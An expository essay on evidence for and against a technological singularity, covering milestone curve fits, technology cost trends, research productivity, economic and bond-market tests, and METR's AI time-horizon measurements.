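Even if the fifteen lists had been properly independent, they could have shared a bias towards recent events, because their authors were all looking back from roughly the same time. Modis also objected to the correlation coefficients that Kurzweil printed on his charts. A steep straight line and a nearly flat one are perfectly correlated, so a high correlation does not show that a curve fits the data.

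Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is therefore inversely proportional to that time. An exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve fitted the resulting values of change about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

| Milestone after the internet (1995) | Exponential forecast | S-curve forecast |
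|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024; first published in 2022) reported that none of the five milestones on the exponential schedule had arrived. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) revised that count, treating the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. It came ten years earlier than he had forecast, and he expects the next around 2050 to 2052. By this count, AI came 28 years after the internet, whereas the exponential required a gap of 14 years and the S-curve 38.

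By Modis's count, the exponential forecast failed badly and the S-curve forecast was not very good either. A proponent of acceleration could still defend the exponential forecast by counting smartphones or gene editing as milestones, and the method does not rule this out. Modis argues that people are unlikely to forget the most important events, and that the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, largely determine his fit. This addresses forgotten events, but not which recent events should count as milestones.

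### One technology's S-curve and the envelope of many

Single technologies usually follow an S-curve, which is hard to tell from an exponential at first. Modis calculates that when a technology reaches 13% of its ceiling, the corresponding exponential is only 15% higher. Ordinary noise in the data could still hide that difference, even though fewer than three doublings remain before the ceiling.

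The ceiling of an S-curve is therefore hard to estimate early. Modis got a ceiling of 9 billion people when he fitted an S-curve to world population in the twentieth century, but 1,750 billion when he used data going back to the time of Christ. He put the uncertainty on the larger figure at up to 75%, which is far too small to account for the difference.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but claims that the envelope, the overall curve formed as one technology replaces another, is exponential. If successive technologies have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, and each takes ten years to reach its limit, overall performance rises tenfold every decade and the envelope is exponential. If the next technology has a ceiling of only 2,000 instead of 10,000, or arrives thirty years late, growth falls below that trend. The earlier S-curves give no information about whether the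 trend will continue.

Modis argues that envelopes are themselves S-curves that eventually level off. His examples include the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves. In Kurzweil's favour, computing went through four changes of hardware in the twentieth century without its progress slowing. This is evidence of a robust trend, though four changes are a small sample from which to infer a law.

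A change of hardware can also keep one measure of performance growing exponentially after another has stopped. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, show that processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip, so the number of transistors and computation per dollar kept growing. Growth in memory capacity slowed more gradually. The capacity of a standard memory chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Kurzweil's statement that "every aspect" of information technology grows exponentially is therefore false if taken literally.

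### What larger collections of data show

Three studies by overlapping groups of researchers tested technology trends statistically. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each with and without an adjustment for size or cost. Five of the six series began in the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting machines and fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter λ. In the notation used here, p = 1 − λ, so λ = 0 means exponential growth and a negative λ means hyperbolic growth.

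The estimates of λ were significantly below zero for all six measures, so growth had been faster than exponential. This supports Kurzweil's claim that computing accelerated over the long run. But the dates at which the fitted curves became infinite were too uncertain to be useful, and the data were insufficient to establish whether the growth was hyperbolic. Two exponentials joined at a break scored better than a hyperbola on five of the six measures, although the differences were small. The economist William Nordhaus had already found a major break in computing speed around the Second World War, when electronics replaced mechanical parts, and a single jump of that kind could produce the same result.

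In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six proposed laws using 10 to 39 years of data for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware and beer. They tested the laws by hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data before some past date and checking its predictions against later data. Wright's law, by which costs fall as a power of the total quantity ever produced, gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, by which costs fall exponentially with time, was nearly as accurate.

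The two laws are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production Q grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to Q^(−m/g), which is Wright's law. Their forecasts differ when production growth slows, because progress then slows under Wright's law but not under Moore's law, where it depends only on time. Extending a chart to 2045 under Wright's law therefore requires a forecast of how much people will make and buy. The research effort behind Moore's law raises a similar difficulty.

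Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, examined how wrong forecasts of technology costs tend to be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Their model assumes that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less certain further into the future. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from six years of data, and the model predicted the spread of errors well once they allowed successive shocks to be correlated.

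More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. If technologies in general were accelerating, forecasts that assume a constant rate should have been too pessimistic. This counts against a law of accelerating returns that covers all technology, though not decisively, because the long-range data are sparse and each forecast uses little history. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster had larger random shocks, which makes computing among the hardest to forecast precisely.

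### Why fast progress in computing does not carry over

All 53 technologies improved roughly exponentially, but at very different rates. The halving times below follow from Farmer and Lafond's estimates of the average yearly change in cost.

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 1.2 years |
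| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 4% | 17 years |
| Milk (United States) | 79 | 2% | about 35 years |

*Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) cites a similar spread from work by Christopher Benson and Christopher Magee, who found improvement rates of 3% to 65% a year across 28 fields of technology. Some costs do not fall. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled.

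Computing has an unusual physical advantage because a smaller transistor is faster, uses less power and costs less to make, yet can still represent a one or a zero. Transport lacks this advantage because the weight of a passenger does not shrink. Airliners fly no faster today than the Boeing 707 did in 1958, even though engineers now design them on far better computers. In energy, an engine or a solar cell can convert only a limited share of the energy it receives, and a cheap component may be a small part of the total cost. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, but the cost of the other equipment in a solar installation fell more slowly.

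In medicine, too, a component can improve faster than the result. DNA sequencing improved faster than transistors, but a sequence only helps a patient if someone can turn it into a treatment, and clinical trials have to wait for human bodies to respond. Better computing can speed up the calculations, but the slower parts of the work then take up a larger share of the total time.

### Progress in everyday life

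The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in 2008 that technical change has slowed in everyday life. Life expectancy in the United States, for example, rose by about 21 years between 1900 and 1950, but by only 9 between 1950 and 2000. Someone who grew up before electricity, cars and aeroplanes arguably saw daily life change more than their grandchildren did.

This is a useful check on charts of transistor counts, because few people want transistors for their own sake. But people's answers depend on when and where they were born, and someone who grew up in rural China in the 1970s would probably disagree with Nordmann. Their answers also depend on which parts of life they consider. Kitchens have changed much less than telephones, and the iPhone was a year old when Nordmann was writing. His impression and the milestone lists both rely on people's sense of what matters, and they support opposite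 conclusions, so both are weak evidence compared with measured costs and performance.

### The curves in 2025 and 2026

Computation per dollar is still growing, but the acceleration that Kurzweil described has stopped. His formula implies a doubling time of about 11 months in 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of machine learning chips was improving by about 30% a year, or doubling every two years and eight months. The doubling time fell from three years to two and then to one, but has since lengthened.

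The level of computing performance per dollar has also fallen below Kurzweil's curve. His formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card launched that January at $2,000, or about $1,100 in 2000 dollars. It performs about 10¹⁴ standard calculations per second, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ of the very low-precision operations that some AI models use. The card therefore falls short of the formula by a factor of about 15 to 500, depending on what counts as a calculation.

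Moore's law in its narrow sense has outlasted the predictions of both Kurzweil and Modis. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, and Modis wrote in 2012 that transistor counts would grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's largest server chip of 2012 had about 3 billion transistors, while Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. Each piece has more than thirty times as many transistors as the Intel chip, which amounts to a doubling about every two and a half years. More transistors no longer bring a proportional fall in price, however, and memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 as AI data centres competed for supply.

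Solar module prices have fallen faster than their historical trend. Extending the 10% yearly decline from 2013 gives a price of about 25 cents per watt in 2025, but wholesale buyers were paying roughly 10 cents. The lower price is within the range of error that Farmer and Lafond's method allows, so it is compatible with a constant average rate of improvement.

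## Research productivity, economic growth and market prices

A performance curve shows how fast a technology improved but not how many people that took. If each doubling takes more work than the one before, steady exponential growth can last only as long as research effort keeps rising. Economists have measured that effort and have also looked for signs of an approaching singularity in national accounts and bond prices.

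### Growth per researcher

In Kremer's model, the growth rate of technology is the number of people multiplied by their research productivity. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, turned this around:

research productivity = (growth rate of A)/S

where A is whatever the research improves, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and S is the effective number of researchers. To find S, they divide research spending by the average earnings of men with a university degree, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. A general rise in graduate pay therefore does not count as extra research, and a less able recruit on a lower salary counts as less than one researcher.

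Many growth models assume that research productivity is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth indefinitely. Chips are a good test of this assumption because transistor counts grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year while research effort rose. In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on chips was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. If productivity had stayed constant, transistor counts would have ended up growing 18 times as fast. Their growth rate hardly changed, so productivity fell by a factor of 18. Other ways of counting research across the industry give factors between 8 and 26, while counting only Intel's research gives 347.

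| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Years for productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 |
| Wheat yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 11 |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 10 |
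| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 |

Medical output is measured by the number of new drugs or the years of life saved, because life expectancy has risen by a fairly constant number of years per decade, not by a constant percentage. Research productivity did not decline in every field. It rose in cotton research if work on pests and weeds is included. In cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

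The figure for the whole economy includes every new field, so it covers the possibility that new fields make up for the exhaustion of old ones, as semiconductors followed steam and electricity. It measures output as growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, that growth slowed by less than half, while research effort rose to 23 times its earlier level. At this rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

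In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) illustrates one likely cause with a toy model. He imagines a field with 100 possible discoveries of random value and difficulty. Researchers arrive one after another, and each makes the most valuable remaining discoveries that a fixed amount of effort allows. On average, the first researcher collects 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet did not base these numbers on data, but the mechanism is plausible and would affect machines as well as people.

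### Whether falling productivity rules out a feedback loop

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses these findings in a philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. He adds that a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He sees no reason to expect AI research to be an exception.

This is a strong argument if the number of researchers is fixed, but an intelligence explosion assumes that better AI amounts to more researchers. The difference is visible in an equation that Bloom and colleagues use:

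(dA/dt)/A = αA^(−β)S

Here α is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. If S is fixed, the feedback exponent p is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential for any β above zero. If S grows in proportion to A, as it might if the technology itself did the research, p is 2 − β, and growth accelerates towards a finite-time singularity if β is below 1.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that each 1% of improvement made the next about 0.2% harder in chips (β = 0.2) and more than 3% harder in the whole economy (β = 3.4). The figure for chips is low because research productivity fell by only about 7% a year while chips improved by 35% a year. A feedback loop, in which each improvement adds to research capacity, would slow down with the economy's β but could speed up with that of chips, provided that twice as many transistors did twice as much research. Falling research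 productivity is therefore good evidence against explosive growth from human research, but weaker evidence about a field where machines do the research. Neither estimate covers AI software.

However, doubling the machines may not double the research. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks in which the slow ones hold back the rest. If AI did half of the tasks instantly and at no cost, his equation implies that a given budget would buy four times as much progress if bottlenecks were moderately strong (θ = −1 in his notation), and twice as much if they were as strong as possible. If AI did 90% of the tasks, the gains would be a hundredfold and tenfold respectively. A single fourfold gain would make up for 26 years of declining research productivity in the US economy. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect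 human judgement to remain a necessary task, particularly where data are sparse.

In another reply to Bloom and colleagues, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. The choice of benchmark matters less for corn, because yields roughly doubled and the gain per researcher fell more than twentyfold even when measured in bushels. Percentage growth is the better benchmark for judging claims of a singularity, because a singularity requires the percentage rate to rise.

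### Innovations per head and disruptive papers

The physicist Jonathan Huebner used a cruder method in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He counted more than 7,000 innovations listed in a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600. He expected it to fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

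Much of this decline comes from dividing by world population, which grew almost fivefold between 1873 and 2005. The rate per head would have fallen by nearly 80% even if the yearly number of innovations had stayed the same. Most of the additional people had no chance to do research, so a count of researchers is more informative. Huebner's list has the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones, but with the opposite effect, because a historian may leave out recent innovations whose importance is not yet clear. The futurist John Smart replied that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where historians do not notice it. He may be right, but his claim cannot be tested by counting innovations.

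*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, 2023) used an index to measure whether each of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents displaced the work it built on. If, in the five years after a paper is published, six papers cite only that paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only the references, its index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. The index is 1 if every later paper cites the new paper alone, and −1 if every one cites it together with its references. Between 1945 and 2010, the average index for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field.

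Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) blamed the decline on gaps in the data. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because nobody can cite its references. Databases list many such papers from earlier decades, often because the references are missing from the record. When Holst and colleagues removed them, most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues answered that a decline remains after adjusting for these papers. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite both a work and its sources, which lowers the index even if science has not changed.

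The size of the decline is therefore in doubt. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant while the total grew enormously. This fits the pattern in chips and crops, where much more effort produced roughly the same results. However, the index only measures citation habits, so it is weaker evidence than crop yields or transistor counts.

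### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Even very fast progress in computing might have little effect on the rest of the economy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year, which would double output about every four years. In his analysis, whether computing leads to a singularity depends on how easily information can replace other things that people buy or companies use in production.

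Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When something becomes cheaper, its share of buyers' spending rises if the elasticity is above 1, because buyers switch to it strongly, and falls if the elasticity is below 1. The table applies this to an illustrative economy with a fixed amount of labour, where capital at first earns 30% of all income and then becomes far more effective.

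| Effectiveness of capital | Output, elasticity 1.25 | Capital's share | Output, elasticity 0.8 | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 63% | 3.1 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,800 | 87% | 3.9 | 1% |

With an elasticity of 0.8, output can never rise much more than fourfold, because labour limits it. With an elasticity of 1.25, capital gradually replaces labour and output can grow without limit. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* quotes the settings of Nordhaus's typical simulation, which uses the higher elasticity and makes capital 10% more effective each year. In this simulation, economic growth speeds up even though technology improves at a constant rate, and passes 20% a year once capital earns about 80% of income. The growth is super-exponential but does not become infinite at any finite date.

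Nordhaus derived one test from consumer demand and six from production, and applied them to American data up to about 2014.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on industries with fast productivity growth | They did not | Negative |
| Total factor productivity speeds up | Average growth of 1.3% a year since 1949, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
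| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a rising rate | 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output | Negative |
| Information capital becomes most of the capital stock | Up from about 5% in 1960 to 10% in 2012 | Positive |
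| Wages grow faster and faster | 2.3% a year in 1960–1990, 2.6% in the 1990s, 1.5% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Five of the seven results were negative. When Nordhaus extended the trends in the other two, he found that a singularity was about a century away or more.

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. For example, they count a smartphone's free map and torch as worth nothing. This objection has some force, because the two tests that came out positive are the two that errors in measuring prices hardly affect. But even those two showed slow change, and capital's share of income can also rise for reasons unrelated to computers, such as higher housing costs.

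The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports later official data in which labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947, leaving 47% for capital and other income. At the pace Nordhaus estimated, capital's share would still reach 80% only around 2100. Pay does not show the expected acceleration either, as hourly compensation rose by just 1.0% over the year after inflation.

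The prices of some capital goods have risen, whereas in Nordhaus's model of a singularity they fall ever faster. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that demand from AI companies had pushed up the price of memory chips, and that software prices had also risen. The chip shortage may be temporary, since it comes during a building boom.

### Spending on AI and economic growth

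The test based on information capital has probably become more positive, because companies are spending so much on data centres. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American investment in data centres, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP). All other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

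Such spending can raise GDP without making anyone more productive. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) describes early estimates that AI investment accounted for 92%, 39% or close to 0% of American growth in 2025. The main disagreement was over imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so if a company buys an imported server for $10,000, statisticians add $10,000 to investment and then subtract the same amount as an import.

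In November 2026, Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, so the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%.

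These figures describe the level of GDP after roughly two years, so the effect on annual growth was smaller still. In Furman's model, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year if the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared. His estimates exclude any productivity gains from using AI. He thinks such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

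The scale of the investment shows that companies expect AI to be valuable. Investors also put enormous sums into railways and fibre-optic cables, with similar hopes, and neither led to a singularity.

### Productivity since the arrival of generative AI

American productivity growth has improved. According to the official figures in The Tribune, output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly figures vary widely, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1%. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

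At 1.5% a year, output per hour doubles in about 47 years, and at 2.2% in about 32. This is a real improvement, but productivity grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004 and then slowed again. The recent average also includes three years before ChatGPT's release. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that the improvement mostly reflects factors older than generative AI, and that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity appears small so far.

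Others already see AI's effect in the productivity figures. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (February 2026) reported the view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as companies entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. On this theory, companies first spend time and money learning to use a new technology, which holds down measured productivity, and the benefits appear later. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas changed position in March 2026 after the data were revised upward, and now finds signs of AI in the national figures.

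Industry data give these claims limited support. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) found that industries using more AI had faster productivity growth, but that AI use explained little of the overall improvement, most of which came from a small set of industries. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of company executives, found that many firms used AI but few used it deeply. The executives also perceived larger gains than could be measured.

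An acceleration that began inside AI laboratories would be slow to appear in national statistics. Carollo and colleagues note that AI tools already seem to speed up research, citing the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem (a famous question about the motion of fluids) and advances in protein science. Two percent productivity growth is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the economy has already entered a singularity in Nordhaus's sense, but only weak evidence against a future intelligence explosion.

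### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial markets react to expectations, so they might show a coming acceleration before output does. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) noted in July that markets had responded strongly to AI news, while data on output and jobs showed few signs of a broad transformation. Share prices are hard to interpret because they can rise if AI companies only take profits from other firms. Government bonds have no direct connection with AI, so their yields are a better guide to what investors expect for the whole economy.

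Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, based a test on real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders have to offer, and borrowers have to pay, higher rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In a simple version of the theory,

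r = δ + γg + x

where r is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, x is the yearly probability of extinction, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, the real interest rate rises by 8 percentage points.

Actual rates have been far lower than this would require. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5% in 2025. In the post where they first made the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets are badly wrong about it.

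Markets could be wrong about explosive growth because a bond's price depends on everyone with money to invest, and the people in Silicon Valley who expect such growth may own too little of that money to move the price. In principle they could profit by borrowing at today's low rates. But they might have to wait years for other investors to agree with them, and they would never collect if AI caused extinction. In March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had still not appeared in interest rates.

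Low interest rates are also weaker evidence against a singularity than the simple formula suggests. Suppose investors think there is a probability q that extinction or unlimited abundance will make money worthless to them before a bond matures. If their other expectations stay the same, the bond loses a fraction q of its value. For a bond that pays out after h years, this adds −ln(1 − q)/h to the annual yield. With a thirty-year bond, a probability of 20% adds about 0.7 percentage points, 50% adds 2.3 points and 90% adds 7.7 points. Today's rates are therefore hard to reconcile with investors who are nearly certain of a singularity within thirty years, but could be compatible with investors who give it a 20% chance.

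Some economists argue that transformative AI could lower interest rates rather than raise them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth may bring people better goods as well as more of the same ones. If a dollar will buy something far more desirable in twenty years, saving it becomes more attractive, and interest rates could fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero.

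### Bond yields around the release of new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested how investors respond to news. In the July 2026 version, they examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The simple theory predicts that yields would rise if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth.

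Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks. To check that this was not chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with those for randomly chosen dates. They also used forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus to separate releases that brought the expected arrival of general AI closer from those that pushed it back. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the first group. Leaving out any one, two or three releases did not remove the pattern.

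Investors therefore seem to take AI progress seriously, but it is unclear what they expect from it. In the simplest model, an average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for good news about AI to do either. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI might shift wealth towards people who own shares, leaving the typical buyer of safe bonds worse off. It might enrich people who save much of their income, or improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

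A follow-up study by Dan Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both kinds of release are news about progress in AI, so expectations of faster technical progress alone would not explain the difference. A possible reason is that closed models leave more of the gains with a few companies and their shareholders, while open-weight models spread them more widely.

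## Measures of whether AI progress is speeding up

Productivity figures and interest rates reflect AI progress only after it has changed what companies or investors do. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, two widely used measures, track AI systems directly. Both show that progress sped up around 2024. The evidence that it has kept speeding up since then, as a finite-time singularity would require, is much weaker.

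### How METR times AI systems

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the abilities of AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

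METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then gives an AI system the same instructions, usually six times per task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve for the probability p that the system succeeds at a task that takes people t minutes:

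ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for more capable systems, and β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p is ½, or 2^(α/β) minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter. If every doubling of task length halves the odds of success, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, because task length must be halved twice to raise the odds from even to four to one.

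A 50% success rate can include some tasks that a model always completes and others that it always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs, since they are self-contained and a program can check the answer. METR compares a two-hour task to what someone new to the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer, could do in two hours.

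The exponential trend comes from the results, because the method does not assume any growth over time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the method does not use the models' release dates.

### Whether the doubling time has shortened

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the estimates in January, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228.

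| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

With both sets of tasks, the doubling time is shorter for later starting dates. Steady growth would give about the same doubling time whatever the starting date, so growth probably did speed up. The size of the change is less certain. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models were the same.

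Nguyen and Fithian found another reason to discount part of the increase. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, they found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40. Some of the fast growth in those years may reflect the choice of tasks. This would not explain the growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

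Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but one that affects only long tasks would. ErnestScribbler could not check, for instance, whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and AI has improved faster than METR's trend shows.

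METR also compared different curves in March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. With data up to GPT-5, the exponential has about half the squared error of the hyperbola when both are fitted directly to the horizons. It is easy to get the opposite result by mistake if the exponential is fitted to the logarithms of the horizons and the hyperbola to the horizons themselves. The hyperbola then has about a sixth of the exponential's squared error, because fitting logarithms allows larger errors at the top of the range, where squared errors are biggest.

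### Where the tasks run out

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails at enough tasks. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. A few weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

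An interval that wide makes it impossible to tell whether growth has sped up. GPT-5, released six months earlier, had a horizon of about 3 hours. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 5 hours, the doubling time over those six months was about eight months, slower than the trend since 2019. If its horizon was 66 hours, the doubling time was about six weeks. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

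In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

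The update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. The time horizon mostly measures progress on such tasks.

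### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A measure that combines many tests can remain useful after models have mastered some of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, and includes only models with scores on at least four. Different models have taken different tests, so simple averages would be misleading. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together.

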